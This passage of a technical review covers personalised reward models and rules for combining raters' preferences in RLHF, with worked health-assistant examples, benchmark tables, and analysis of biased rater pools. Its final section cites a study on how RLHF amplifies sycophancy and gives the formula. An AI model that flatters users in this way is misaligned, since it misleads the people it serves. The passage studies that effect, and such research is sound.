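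$$\mathbb{E}\big[g^\top G\, g\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\lambda_i \cdot g)^2\big], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}_i\big[\lambda_i\lambda_i^\top\big]$$

which is the average squared error that $g$ causes in users' scores. Among models whose user weights are almost correct, any error that changes the recommendations enough to matter must keep this quantity above some fixed positive number. It is enough for $G$ to have full rank, meaning that every direction matters to at least some users. If the dimensions are brevity and warmth, a population that cares only about brevity fails this test, while one with some users who care about each passes.

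When the condition holds, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. Kang proves that when it fails, regret grows at least as fast as a constant times $\log T$ over $T$ rounds, for any learner in a broad class. This lower bound rises without limit but slowly, only doubling between a thousand rounds and a million.

For training on a fixed dataset, the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of labels, so cutting it from 1% to 0.1% takes no more extra labels than cutting it from 10% to 1%. This is far faster than the square-root rate in Park and colleagues' lower bound because of an additional assumption that each user's best answer beats the runner-up by at least a fixed margin. Once the estimated scores are accurate to within half that margin, the system ranks the right answer first, and more precision doesn't reduce the loss further. Park and colleagues'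 worst case allows the margin to be arbitrarily small.

The margin assumption may also account for most of the benefit that Kang credits to diversity. When each existing user's best answer wins by a fixed margin, an error in the shared dimensions that barely changes their scores can't change which answer is best. So for a fixed set of users, the condition seems to hold automatically. Kang's theorem for fixed datasets assumes the margin and some standard regularity conditions, but not diversity. Diversity clearly matters for newcomers, who may care about things that existing users ignore, but Kang's main theorems cover a fixed set of users.

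The supporting evidence comes from simulations. With ten users and ten shared dimensions, nearly all the regret occurred early in a run of 400,000 rounds. Kang reports no run with a population that lacks diversity, so the simulations don't show how much difference diversity makes.

### Results with real raters

PRISM is the main test of personal reward models on real people, because it records who gave each rating. Its 1,500 participants rated answers from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100 (*PEARL*, 2026). Reddit TLDR, which consists of people's choices between two summaries of a Reddit post, has far fewer raters but many more labels from each. Cai and colleagues removed people with fewer than 50 labels, which left 40 raters with about 3,750 labels each, and deliberately trained on only a small part of these labels.

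The table shows how often each model predicted which of two answers a person preferred.

| Data | Study | Training data per person | Pooled model | Personal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Cai and colleagues | About 3 conversations | 64.4% | 64.9% |
| PRISM | Lee and colleagues | Under 6 conversations | 60.1% | 61.8% |
| Reddit TLDR | Cai and colleagues | 100 labels (50 for newcomers) | 67.8% | 68.8% |
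| Reddit TLDR | Cai and colleagues | 150 labels (50 for newcomers) | 68.1% | 69.3% |
| Reddit TLDR | Lee and colleagues | 150 labels | 60.9% | 62.9% |

The gains range from half a point to two points. Cai and colleagues report higher headline figures, 65.3% on PRISM and up to 69.7% on Reddit TLDR, but those versions use features from a newer pretrained reward model than most of the comparison models do. For a fairer comparison, the table gives the results with the older features.

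A better base model helps more than personalisation. In *PEBS*, replacing a pooled reward model of 0.5 billion parameters with one of 7 billion raised accuracy on PRISM by about three percentage points, to 64.0%. None of the five earlier personalisation methods that Cai and colleagues tested beat the pooled model on PRISM, and Kang cites other work in which pooled models often matched or outperformed personal ones.

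These gains could be small even if people's tastes differ substantially. Going by the numerical example, we should expect little improvement from three conversations per person. Raters also contradict themselves, which limits how well any model can predict them, and nobody has measured that limit for PRISM. The slightly larger gains on Reddit TLDR fit the idea that more labels per person help, but the two datasets also differ in their tasks and raters.

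Cai and colleagues also report that their model was only 38% accurate for the worst-served tenth of PRISM users, which is worse than guessing. They see these users as having unusual preferences and give them extra weight in training. But chance could produce about the same figure. PRISM yields about 19 pairs per participant in *PEBS*, so perhaps ten would be left for testing. If a model were right 65% of the time for every user, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37% on ten pairs. To find the users the model really serves badly, one would have to select the worst users on one set of labels and test them on another.

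### Results with synthetic users

Gains look larger when the users are simulated. PersonalLLM simulates each user with a different weighting of ten existing reward models. With the most varied users, Lee and colleagues report 95.3% accuracy for their method and 90.4% for a pooled model. With the least varied users, the gap narrows from 4.9 points to 1.9.

Such simulated users suit these methods unusually well because their tastes are weighted sums of ten shared scores, which is the structure a low-dimensional reward model assumes. The comparisons can also be easy, as in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026), which pairs each user's highest-ranked answer with the lowest-ranked one. Two other common benchmarks, UF-P-2 and UF-P-4, build their users from different dimensions of answer quality, according to *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026). A good score on any of these shows that a method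 can recover a simple structure when one exists, but it is weak evidence that real tastes have that structure.

Even on synthetic users, a method can overfit to limited data. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, an earlier method called PReF scored 94% for users in its training data but 81% for new users, well below the pooled model. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, two of the methods tested got worse after adapting to 50 examples from a user.

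### Why small groups are learned worst

When a developer trains a separate reward model for each group, each model's typical error falls as one over the square root of the number of labels from its group. If a minority supplies 1% of 100,000 labels, its model is trained on 1,000 labels and the majority's on 99,000, so the minority model's error is about ten times as large. Methods that aim to serve the worst-off group can fail as a result, because they rely on an accurate estimate of what that group wants.

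Sorting raters by EM can also misplace those who belong to a small group. In the earlier example, a rater who chose three long answers out of four had a 94% chance of belonging to the type that likes long answers. If that type makes up only 1% of raters, the same choices give a 14% chance, and most of the rater's labels would go towards training the majority's model.

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) try to help small groups by learning shared reward dimensions from everybody's labels. They model each group's reward as a mixture of these dimensions, so a small group's labels mainly have to determine the proportions. Their error bound for every group falls with the size of the whole dataset instead of the size of the group. This looks too optimistic, since the bound would be the same for a group with no labels, whose proportions nobody could estimate. Park and colleagues'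 lower bound suggests that the part of the error from estimating the proportions still depends on the group's own labels.

Their experiments use simulated groups. In one experiment, the model writes film reviews, and the majority wants them short while the minority mostly wants them positive. In the other, the model solves school mathematics problems, and the majority mainly wants brief solutions while the minority mainly wants solutions that use guiding questions. The table gives the minority's average score for the trained model's answers. Training on the groups' true rewards gave scores of 0.81 for reviews and 0.41 for mathematics.

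| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared dimensions | Mathematics, separate models | Mathematics, shared dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing helped whenever the minority supplied 10% of the data or less, but on mathematics, separate models did better at 15% and 20%. This resembles the crossover between pooled and personal models, since a group with enough labels of its own no longer gains from sharing a structure with others. The exact crossover point is uncertain, because the separate models' mathematics score fell from 0.24 to 0.14 when the minority's share rose from 1% to 5%, which suggests that results vary a lot between training runs.

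Sharing helps least when a minority cares about something that the majority ignores. Suppose only speakers of one dialect notice whether an answer uses it correctly. The majority's labels then contain no information about how well an answer uses the dialect, so a shared model has to learn this from the minority's labels alone, just as a separate model for the minority would.

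## Rules for combining raters' preferences

A developer who knew exactly how much every rater valued every answer would still need a rule for combining those values. Mathematics can show what each rule does, but deciding who should lose out when raters' preferences conflict is a value judgement.

Suppose people often ask a health assistant about a medicine they have just started taking. The assistant can give a brief answer, a technical one, or a step-by-step one in plain words. Three groups use it, and the table shows how much each group values each answer on a scale from 0 to 10.

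| Group | Share | Brief | Technical | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsers | 40% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Experts | 35% | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Beginners | 25% | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Average | | 2.9 | 3.25 | 4.65 |

Assume that the raters are a fair sample of the users, always choose the answer they value more, and compare all three pairs equally often. The step-by-step answer has the highest average utility, but reward training follows the Borda count, which ranks answers by their average win rate. The technical answer comes first with 55%, followed by the brief answer with 52.5% and the step-by-step answer with 42.5%. The model would then give beginners the one answer that is useless to them. A developer who cares most about the worst-served group would choose the brief answer, since every group values it at 2 or more. All three rules are reasonable, and collecting more labels would not settle which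 one to use.

### A majority cycle and the lottery that answers it

In this example, 65% of people prefer the brief answer to the technical one, 75% prefer the technical answer to the step-by-step one, and 60% prefer the step-by-step answer to the brief one. Each person's preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences are circular, a pattern voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle.

No set of scores can reproduce these win rates. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the brief answer would have to score 0.62 points above the technical one, the technical answer 1.10 above the step-by-step one, and the step-by-step answer 0.41 above the brief one, which would put the brief answer 2.13 points above itself.

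Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that giving a reward model richer features can make the problem worse. If the features don't distinguish two answers, the model has to give both the same score, which loses information but may hide a cycle in the preferences. Finer features recover the information but expose more cycles that no score can fit. In experiments on three real preference datasets, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

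Nash learning from human feedback drops the scores and works with the win rates directly. It treats training as a game between two policies. Each policy produces an answer, a random member of the population picks the better one, and the developer looks for the policy with the best worst-case result:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that the person prefers the answer from $\pi$. Any policy that always gives the same answer loses to some rival here. For example, one that always answers briefly loses 60% of the time to one that always answers step by step. The solution is a lottery. In a three-way cycle, each answer's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. The margins are 50 points between technical and step-by-step, 20 between step-by-step and brief, and 30 between brief and technical, so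 the lottery gives the brief answer 50% of the time, the technical one 20% and the step-by-step one 30%.

We can check this by comparing the lottery with a policy that always gives the technical answer. The lottery draws the brief answer 50% of the time and wins 65% of those comparisons, draws the technical answer 20% of the time and ties, and draws the step-by-step answer 30% of the time and wins 25%. Counting a tie as half a win, its overall win rate is 50%. The same holds against the other two answers, so no other policy can beat the lottery on average.

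Voting theorists have studied such "maximal lotteries" for decades. A language model has too many possible answers for developers to solve the game directly, so they approximate the solution by self-play, training the policy to beat answers from its earlier versions. As in ordinary RLHF, a KL penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model.

The lottery gives more than one answer a chance only when no answer beats all the others. If one answer has a majority over each rival, Nash learning gives that answer every time, even if the majority is 51%. It would therefore leave out Pell Grants in the college-aid example, just as reward training does. Halpern and colleagues add that exact copies of an answer don't affect the result, but near-copies can change it, however close they are.

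### How much average utility a rule can lose

In the running example, reward training with no KL penalty delivers an average utility of 3.25 when 4.65 was available, which is worse by a factor of 1.43. Nash learning delivers 3.5, a factor of 1.33. A different population could reverse that order. Gölz and colleagues therefore compare methods by their distortion, which is the largest such factor over all possible populations:

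$$\text{distortion} = \max_{\text{populations}}\; \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility delivered}}$$

They assume unlimited data, utilities between 0 and 1, and raters who follow the Bradley-Terry formula with probability $\sigma(\eta\,(u(A)-u(B)))$ of choosing A over B. The number $\eta$ measures how consistently raters choose the answer they value more. If each person gives only one label, no method can guarantee a distortion below

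$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

when there are many possible answers. The proof uses the construction described earlier, in which a small minority loves one special answer and the labels don't show which one it is. Nash learning attains this limit exactly. For reward training and DPO without a KL penalty, the best guarantee that Gölz and colleagues prove is the square of it.

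| $\eta$ | Chance of choosing a perfect answer over a worthless one | Nash learning | Upper limit for reward training and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.66 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The true distortion of reward training may be lower than the value in the last column, but for large $\eta$ it is at least about $\eta$, twice that of Nash learning. Distortion grows with $\eta$ because more consistent raters reveal less about how strongly they feel. A rater who almost always picks their favourite makes nearly the same choices whether they care a little or a lot.

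Nash learning attains the limit because the policy with the highest average utility is one of the rivals it must at least tie with. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is $L = \tfrac14$, and its average slope between 0 and $\eta$ is $\ell = (\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12)/\eta$. For any two utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma\big(\eta(u-v)\big) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \eta\,(L\,u - \ell\,v)$$

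The right side is linear, so averaging it over people and answers turns individual utilities into average utilities. Let $U_{\text{Nash}}$ and $U_{\text{best}}$ be the average utilities of the Nash policy and the best policy. The Nash policy wins at least half its contests against the best one, so

$$0 \le L\,U_{\text{Nash}} - \ell\,U_{\text{best}}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \frac{U_{\text{best}}}{U_{\text{Nash}}} \le \frac{L}{\ell}$$

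which equals the limit above. The Borda winner need not tie with the best answer. It only has to do at least as well against the average opponent. The proof for reward training therefore applies the inequality twice, once to each answer's contests with that opponent, and this squares the factor.

A limit on how far the policy can move from the starting model doesn't affect the guarantee for Nash learning, but it can make reward training do very badly. Suppose $\eta = 10$ and there are three answers, X, Y and Z. One person in 5,000 values Y at 1 and the others at 0, while everyone else values Z at 1, X at 0.1 and Y at 0. Both X and Y almost always lose to Z, but Y wins slightly more often (0.025% of the time, against 0.022% for X) because its few supporters almost always choose it over Z. If nearly every comparison involves Z, the reward model scores Y above X, although X has 500 times the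 average utility. This does no harm if the policy can give Z. But if the starting model almost never gives Z, the limit keeps the policy mostly to X and Y, and training favours Y.

Gölz and colleagues prove that this loss can grow exponentially with $\eta$, and without limit if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently. Their proof of the exponential loss relies on compared answers very unlike those the starting model gives. In this example, Z would have to make up more than 99.99% of the sampled answers. Usual practice is closer to comparing answers from the starting model itself, and how badly reward training can do in that case is still an open question.

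Distortion also depends on where the utility scale starts. Adding 5 to every utility in the health example changes nobody's preferences but lowers the factor for reward training from 1.43 to 1.17. So these results are more useful for comparing the worst cases of different methods than for predicting how much users of a real model lose.

### Guarantees for each group

Nash learning's guarantee covers the population's average, so it allows a policy that serves most people well and a minority badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to every group on a list that the developer draws up in advance. Their method can give different people different answers, based on information about the user from settings or memory.

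If the groups don't overlap, the developer can run Nash learning separately on each. But a user who is an expert, over 60 and a parent may belong to three groups, and can receive only one answer. Treating every combination of traits as its own group would split the data too finely, since ten yes-or-no traits have up to 1,024 combinations.

The new method keeps one lottery and one weight for each group. It answers a user with a weighted mix of the lotteries of every group the user belongs to. After each comparison, it shifts all those groups' lotteries towards the winning answer and gives more weight to the groups whose lotteries would have done better than the mix. The final policy averages the policies from all rounds.

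With enough data, each group's average utility comes within the Nash learning factor of what the best single lottery for that group would give it. If a group's members all share a favourite answer, the factor approaches 1. For example, if low-income students are on the list of groups, the assistant learns to mention Pell Grants to them, however few they are. In the health example, each group would get its favourite answer, which raises average utility to 6.15, compared with 4.65 for the best single answer.

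As with separate reward models, accurate results for a small group require more data in total. With $m$ answers and $T$ comparisons, the error for a group with population share $p_k$ is roughly $\sqrt{m/(T p_k)}$ when the method chooses which pairs to ask about, ignoring slowly growing factors. The number of groups on the list matters much less, because the error depends only on its logarithm.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using one simulated comparison per person for training. For each of six groups, they divided the highest utility that a single lottery could have given the group by the utility the group received. For the worst-served group, this ratio was 1.08 under the new method and 1.28 under Nash learning. Nash learning therefore did worse for that group than serving everyone a coffee at random, which gave 1.12. In a second test,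 Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The corresponding ratios were 1.07 under the new method and 1.36 under Nash learning.

Both tests use a few fixed options, and the researchers chose the coffee groups partly by looking at a sample of the ratings. Nobody has yet trained a language model this way. The method also requires data on each user's groups during both training and use, and its guarantees don't cover groups that the developer left off the list.

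### The worst-off group and the largest regret

Some developers may have to give everyone the same answer and still want to protect minorities. One option is to maximise the utility of the worst-off group, often called max-min. According to Park and colleagues, a 2024 method called MaxMin-RLHF follows this egalitarian principle. Park and colleagues themselves study a family of rules that includes both max-min and average utility. With $N$ people whose utilities are $r_i$, the combined score is

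$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_i e^{\alpha r_i}\Big)$$

As $\alpha$ approaches zero, this becomes the average, and as $\alpha$ falls towards minus infinity, it becomes the lowest utility. In the health example, the step-by-step answer still wins at $\alpha = -0.25$, with a score of 3.4 against 2.8 for the brief one. At $\alpha = -0.5$, the brief answer wins by 2.8 to 2.6. A developer therefore has to choose a value of $\alpha$, which sets how much extra weight the badly served get.

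Max-min can also be applied to mixes of answers. The best mix here is 83% brief and 17% technical, which gives every group at least 2.83. That is good for browsers, who can't get more than 3 from any answer, but beginners get only 3.3 when they could have had 10.

Minimising the largest regret avoids this. A group's regret is the utility of its favourite answer minus the utility it gets. With the step-by-step answer, browsers and experts each have a regret of 2 points and beginners have none. Beginners' regret would be 6 points with the brief answer and 10 with the technical one. So this rule picks the step-by-step answer, or a mix that gives that answer with 81% probability. Chidambaram and colleagues use the rule to combine the policies they train for different types of rater into a single policy.

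Critics object that such rules compare utilities between groups. The objection applies most strongly to max-min, which depends on absolute utility levels that can't be inferred from raters' comparisons. Regret depends only on gaps between utilities, but it is still sensitive to scale. If browsers' utilities were ten times as large, the step-by-step answer would leave them 20 points worse off, and the brief answer would have the smallest maximum regret.

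Average utility also needs a common scale for gaps, so minimising regret is no worse in this respect. Multiplying the groups' utilities instead of adding them requires less comparison between groups, because the ranking stays the same if one group's scale changes, although it does require a meaningful zero. Multiplying also favours equality. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one answer worth 2 to everybody and another worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both answers average 2, but the products of the two halves' utilities are 4 and 3.

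Another way is to compare each person's outcome only with other possible outcomes for that same person. Wojtowicz and colleagues maximise average utility subject to a floor for each person, such as being no worse off than if the model chose at random. They prove that this is equivalent to maximising a weighted average that gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below their floor. In data from 2,387 people who compared language models' answers, both reward training and maximising average utility left some people worse off than random choice would have. Floors prevented this, but stricter floors lowered average utility more, mostly because of a few people with unusual preferences.

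A strict floor in effect lets any group veto a policy that leaves it worse off than random choice. In the health example, any change from random choice that helps one group hurts another, so random choice is the only policy that meets the floor. Its average is 3.6, compared with 4.65 for the step-by-step answer.

Critics also object that using these rules requires knowing which group each rater belongs to. Chidambaram and colleagues infer the groups from the labels by expectation-maximisation, while Wojtowicz and colleagues set a floor for each individual, which requires no groups. Both methods need enough labels from each rater to estimate what that rater wants.

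### Giving each view its share

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that reward training and Nash learning can both change abruptly. Without a KL penalty, if 50.1% of people prefer A to B, both methods give A every time. If the share falls to 49.9%, both give B every time. Kim and colleagues propose two new requirements, or axioms:

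- Under population-proportional representation, an answer's probability must be at least some positive fraction of the share of people who rank it first.
- Under population-bounded robustness, a group that misreports its preferences can't push its favourite's probability above a limit that rises in a straight line with the group's size. The limit reaches 100% only when the group is the whole population.

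Picking a random person and giving their favourite answer would satisfy both. But comparisons from anonymous raters don't generally reveal how many people rank each answer first, so the researchers work with an upper limit. For each answer $y$, they find its worst win rate against any rival:

$$u(y) = \min_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z)$$

Raters whose favourite answer is $y$ choose it over every other answer, so their share can't be larger than $u(y)$. The algorithm gives each answer a probability proportional to this limit, and doesn't require information about which group a rater belongs to.

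In the health example, the worst win rates are 40% for the brief answer, 35% for the technical one and 25% for the step-by-step one. They add up to 100%, so each limit must equal the answer's true share, and the algorithm reproduces the three groups' sizes exactly. It is less accurate when people share a second choice. In the earlier population where half the people like length and half dislike it, every win rate is 50%, so each length gets a third of the probability, although nobody ranks medium first. In general, each answer gets at least its true share divided by the sum of the limits, which is 1.5 in this population. The developer can calculate that sum from the data.

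Kim and colleagues prove that no method can satisfy both proportionality and majority rule, because any method that gives every group's favourite some chance of being chosen must sometimes pass over an answer that beats all the others. Their algorithm has a setting that moves it gradually from one principle to the other. They tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Films chosen by reward training beat a random film 78% of the time, but some people's favourites had no chance of being chosen. At its most proportional setting, their algorithm won only 60% of the time, but every film had at least 49% of its proportional share.

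In an experiment that fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on simulated raters, the new method was no more proportional than DPO overall. It did slightly better when raters differed in expertise and worse when they differed in preferred style. This isn't surprising, since DPO's KL penalty already stops the policy from always giving one answer. The case for proportionality also depends on the question. For example, if a tenth of raters prefer an answer with the wrong dose, a proportional model gives the wrong dose a tenth of the time.

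### Sets of reward models that reproduce the disagreement

A developer can also postpone the choice of rule by keeping several reward models. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that four of them developed in 2025. It fits a small set of reward models, each of which ranks the answers consistently, and weights them so that the weighted share of models ranking answer A above answer B matches the share of people who prefer A to B. The researchers call such a set pairwise calibrated.

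In the health example, three reward models would be enough. One ranks the answers as browsers do, one as experts do and one as beginners do, with weights of 40%, 35% and 25%. Together they reproduce the 65%, 75% and 60% majorities exactly, which no single reward model can do. The method doesn't need to sort raters into clusters first.

However, the models in the set may not represent real groups of people. In the population split between long and short answers, every pair has a 50% win rate. A set with one model that ranks medium, long, short and another that ranks short, long, medium would match those rates equally well, although no one in the population has either ranking. Calibration to win rates also leaves out how strongly people feel.

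The set's effect on minorities depends on how the developer uses it. The assistant could show several answers side by side, draft a compromise, let users pick the model closest to their own views, or choose one model at random each time. Choosing at random gives each view its share of the answers, much like the proportional method. Showing several answers or letting users pick a model lets beginners get the step-by-step answer whenever they want it.

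### Why raters may misreport

The rules so far assume that raters answer honestly. Under the Borda count, the beginners' honest choices in the health example lead to the technical answer, which is worth nothing to them. They would do better by falsely claiming to prefer the brief answer to the step-by-step one.

| Average win rate | Brief | Technical | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest choices | 52.5% | 55% | 42.5% |
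| Beginners misreport | 65% | 55% | 30% |

The brief answer now wins, and beginners get 4 points instead of 0. Only slightly more than a fifth of beginners, about 5% of all raters, need to lie for this to happen. Average utility falls from 3.25 to 2.9 because experts lose more than the others gain.

Lying can also backfire. If browsers tried to help the brief answer by claiming that the technical one is worse than the step-by-step one, the step-by-step answer, which they like least, would win with 62.5%. So raters need some idea of what others will say to misreport successfully. A contractor who sees one pair at a time may not have this information, but an organised campaign on a public voting site could get it more easily.

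Kim and colleagues used their film data to measure how much a group could gain by misreporting its preferences. They let one group at a time misreport in the way that most helped its favourite. On average, the favourite's probability rose by 5.5 percentage points under reward training, 1.7 under Nash learning and 0.09 under a nearly proportional version of their own method.

Picking a rater at random and following that person's choice removes any incentive to misreport, since a rater's report matters only when that rater is picked. But Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this rule can deliver almost none of the achievable gain in average utility when a small group strongly wants something that most people mildly oppose. The loss was limited in the four real datasets they examined because that pattern didn't arise.

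They also prove that ordinary reward training gives error-free raters no reason to lie if the language model then picks between two answers with the probabilities that the reward model predicts. This suggests that much of the incentive to lie comes from the next step, in which the policy almost always picks the higher-scoring answer, even when the scores are close.

Park and colleagues consider raters who report probabilities instead of choosing an answer, which makes exaggeration possible. In their example, one rater gives answer 1 a 60% probability of being better, and everyone else gives it 20%. The rule takes the lowest probability that anyone gives each answer, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If everyone is honest, answer 1 gets 33%. If the lone rater claims 87%, it gets 60%, which is what that rater wanted. A single rater has this much power only because the rule uses the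 minimum. Under a simple average, one exaggeration among 1,000 raters would barely change the result.

Park and colleagues discourage dishonest reports by charging raters for their influence. The developer picks the pooled opinion that minimises the total distance from all reports. Each rater then pays the amount by which their report increased everyone else's total distance. Suppose Ana believes 60%, three others report 20%, and distance is the squared difference. If Ana reports honestly, the pooled opinion moves from 20% to 30%. She pays 0.03 and the pooled opinion is a distance of 0.09 from her belief, for a total loss of 0.12. If she claims 100%, the pooled opinion moves to 40%, which is closer to her belief, but her payment rises to 0.12 and her total loss to 0.16. Park and colleagues prove that honesty is always a rater's best policy under this scheme, whatever the others report.

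The proof assumes that the developer can charge raters, and that it knows how they measure distance from their own opinion and the rate at which they weigh this distance against money. It doesn't cover raters who coordinate. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charges as a tax, or that a company could deduct them from raters' pay. The scheme could easily go wrong with paid contractors. Those who care about the pay but not the model would avoid the charge by reporting whatever the others are likely to say, and the developer would fail to measure how much raters disagree. In the example, Ana would pay nothing if she reported 20%.

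The table compares the rules in the health example, assuming honest raters and no KL penalty.

| Rule | Result | What the developer must know | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | Step-by-step | Utility gaps on a common scale | People with strong preferences |
| Borda count (reward training, DPO) | Technical | Average win rates | People whose favourite others also rank highly |
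| Nash learning | 50% brief, 20% technical, 30% step-by-step | Win rates for every pair | Majorities |
| Groupwise Nash learning | Each group's favourite | Win rates within groups, and each user's groups | Listed groups whose members agree |
| Max-min | Brief | Utility levels for each group | Groups that get little from any answer |
| Smallest maximum regret | Step-by-step | Utility gaps for each group | Groups with the most to lose |
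| Population-proportional | 40% brief, 35% technical, 25% step-by-step | Each answer's worst win rate | Every group, roughly by size |
| Calibrated reward models | Depends on how the developer uses them | Win rates for every pair | Depends on how the developer uses them |

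## How an unrepresentative rater pool changes decisions

In the health example, the raters were a fair sample of the assistant's users, so any disappointing result came from the rule that combined their preferences. Developers rarely have a fair sample. Suppose a developer must decide whether an assistant should answer frankly or cautiously. Half the assistant's users belong to group A and prefer the frank answer 80% of the time. The other half belong to group B and prefer it 30% of the time. Only a fifth of the raters belong to group A.

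| | Share of group A | Win rate of the frank answer |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | 50% | 55% |
| Rater pool | 20% | 40% |

The population leans towards the frank answer but the raters lean towards the cautious one, so the developer makes the wrong choice. Any pool with less than 40% of its raters from group A would lead to the same error. Such a pool can arise without anyone intending it. If equal numbers from both groups apply for the work, a screening test that passes 20% of group A and 80% of group B produces the pool described here.

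With two groups, the error in the win rate is the product of two differences:

$$(q - s)(p_A - p_B) = (0.2 - 0.5)(0.8 - 0.3) = -0.15$$

Here $q$ and $s$ are group A's shares of the pool and the population, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two groups' win rates. A small skew in the pool can therefore matter more on a question that divides the groups sharply than a large skew does on a question where they nearly agree.

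### Three errors in one score

Let $m$ be the population's average utility gap between the two answers, which is what the developer wants to know. Standard training on unlimited labels from the population would give a score gap $r_{\text{pop}}$, and unlimited labels from the pool would give $r_{\text{pool}}$. The developer's actual labels give $\hat r$. The total error is then

$$\hat r - m = \underbrace{(\hat r - r_{\text{pool}})}_{\text{sampling noise}} + \underbrace{(r_{\text{pool}} - r_{\text{pop}})}_{\text{composition bias}} + \underbrace{(r_{\text{pop}} - m)}_{\text{aggregation bias}}$$

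If the members of each group share one utility function and choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, group A values the frank answer 1.39 points above the cautious one, and group B values it 0.85 points below. The average gap $m$ is 0.27. A win rate of 55% corresponds to a score gap of 0.20, and a win rate of 40% to −0.41.

| Labels from the pool | Typical sampling noise | Composition bias | Aggregation bias | Typical total error |
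|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | −0.61 | −0.07 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | −0.61 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | −0.61 | −0.07 | 0.67 |

Collecting a million labels removes the noise but barely reduces the error. Both biases favour the cautious answer in this example, but they can also offset each other. For example, a pool with 53% of its raters from group A would come closer to average utility than a representative one.

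The usual error bars do not account for the bias from an unrepresentative pool. With 1,000 labels, the standard error of the win rate is about 1.5 percentage points, so the developer would report a 95% confidence interval of roughly 37% to 43%, well below the true 55%. More data from this pool makes the right decision less likely. The frank answer wins 40% of the time with a single label, 25% with a majority vote of 11 labels, and only 2% with a majority vote of 101.

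Eleven randomly drawn users with one label each would give a typical error of 15 points, the same as unlimited labels from the pool. Large surveys can have the same problem. Harvard (2021) describes an analysis of a Facebook-based survey of COVID-19 vaccination that reached 250,000 people. After adjustment for bias, its effective sample size in April 2021 was less than 10. A poll of 1,000 people, whose organisers lent tablets to those without internet access, came close to the official figures.

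*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) uses terms from survey statistics to describe how such gaps arise. Over-coverage means the pool includes people outside the target population, such as contractors who will never use the product. Under-coverage means some of the target population had no way to enter the pool, perhaps because they don't do online piecework. Non-response means people refuse or can't take part. A small pool can also be unrepresentative by chance. If a developer recruited 40 raters at random from the users in the example, group A's share would typically miss 50% by eight points. That would shift the win rate by four points, and more labels from the same 40 people would not correct it.

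Agreement among raters doesn't rule out bias either. *BA-DPO* (2026) splits each rater's bias into a part that all raters share and a personal deviation. The policy never receives the rater's identity, so it can represent only the shared part. It can represent that part because a shared bias towards formal answers, for example, is indistinguishable from a higher reward for formal answers. If contractors all like formality half a point more than users do, no one can detect the difference from the contractors' labels.

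### How policy training enlarges the error

Policy training turns a modest error in the scores into a large change in behaviour. If the model starts out giving the frank and cautious answers equally often, and the frank answer's win rate is $w$, the exact solution for the trained policy gives

$$\frac{\pi(\text{frank})}{\pi(\text{cautious})} = \left(\frac{w}{1-w}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The table shows how often the trained model answers frankly.

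| Penalty $\beta$ | Trained on the pool | Trained on the target population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 88% |

Setting $\beta$ to 0.1 has the same effect as multiplying every reward by ten, and it increases the difference between the two models from 15 percentage points to 86. Aggregation bias has little effect by comparison, since a model trained on the true average utility gap would have given the frank answer 94% of the time. Compared with the model trained on the population, the model trained on the pool lowers group A's utility by 1.2 points per answer and raises group B's by 0.7.

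Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this. Let $g(y)$ measure any behaviour, for example 1 if an answer is frank and 0 if not. Then the change that training brings about is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the starting model. (Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one here.) A behaviour becomes more common exactly when, among the starting model's answers, it goes together with a high value of $e^{r/\beta}$. In the example the covariance is −0.246 and $Z$ is 0.509, so the frank answer loses 48 percentage points and ends at 2%.

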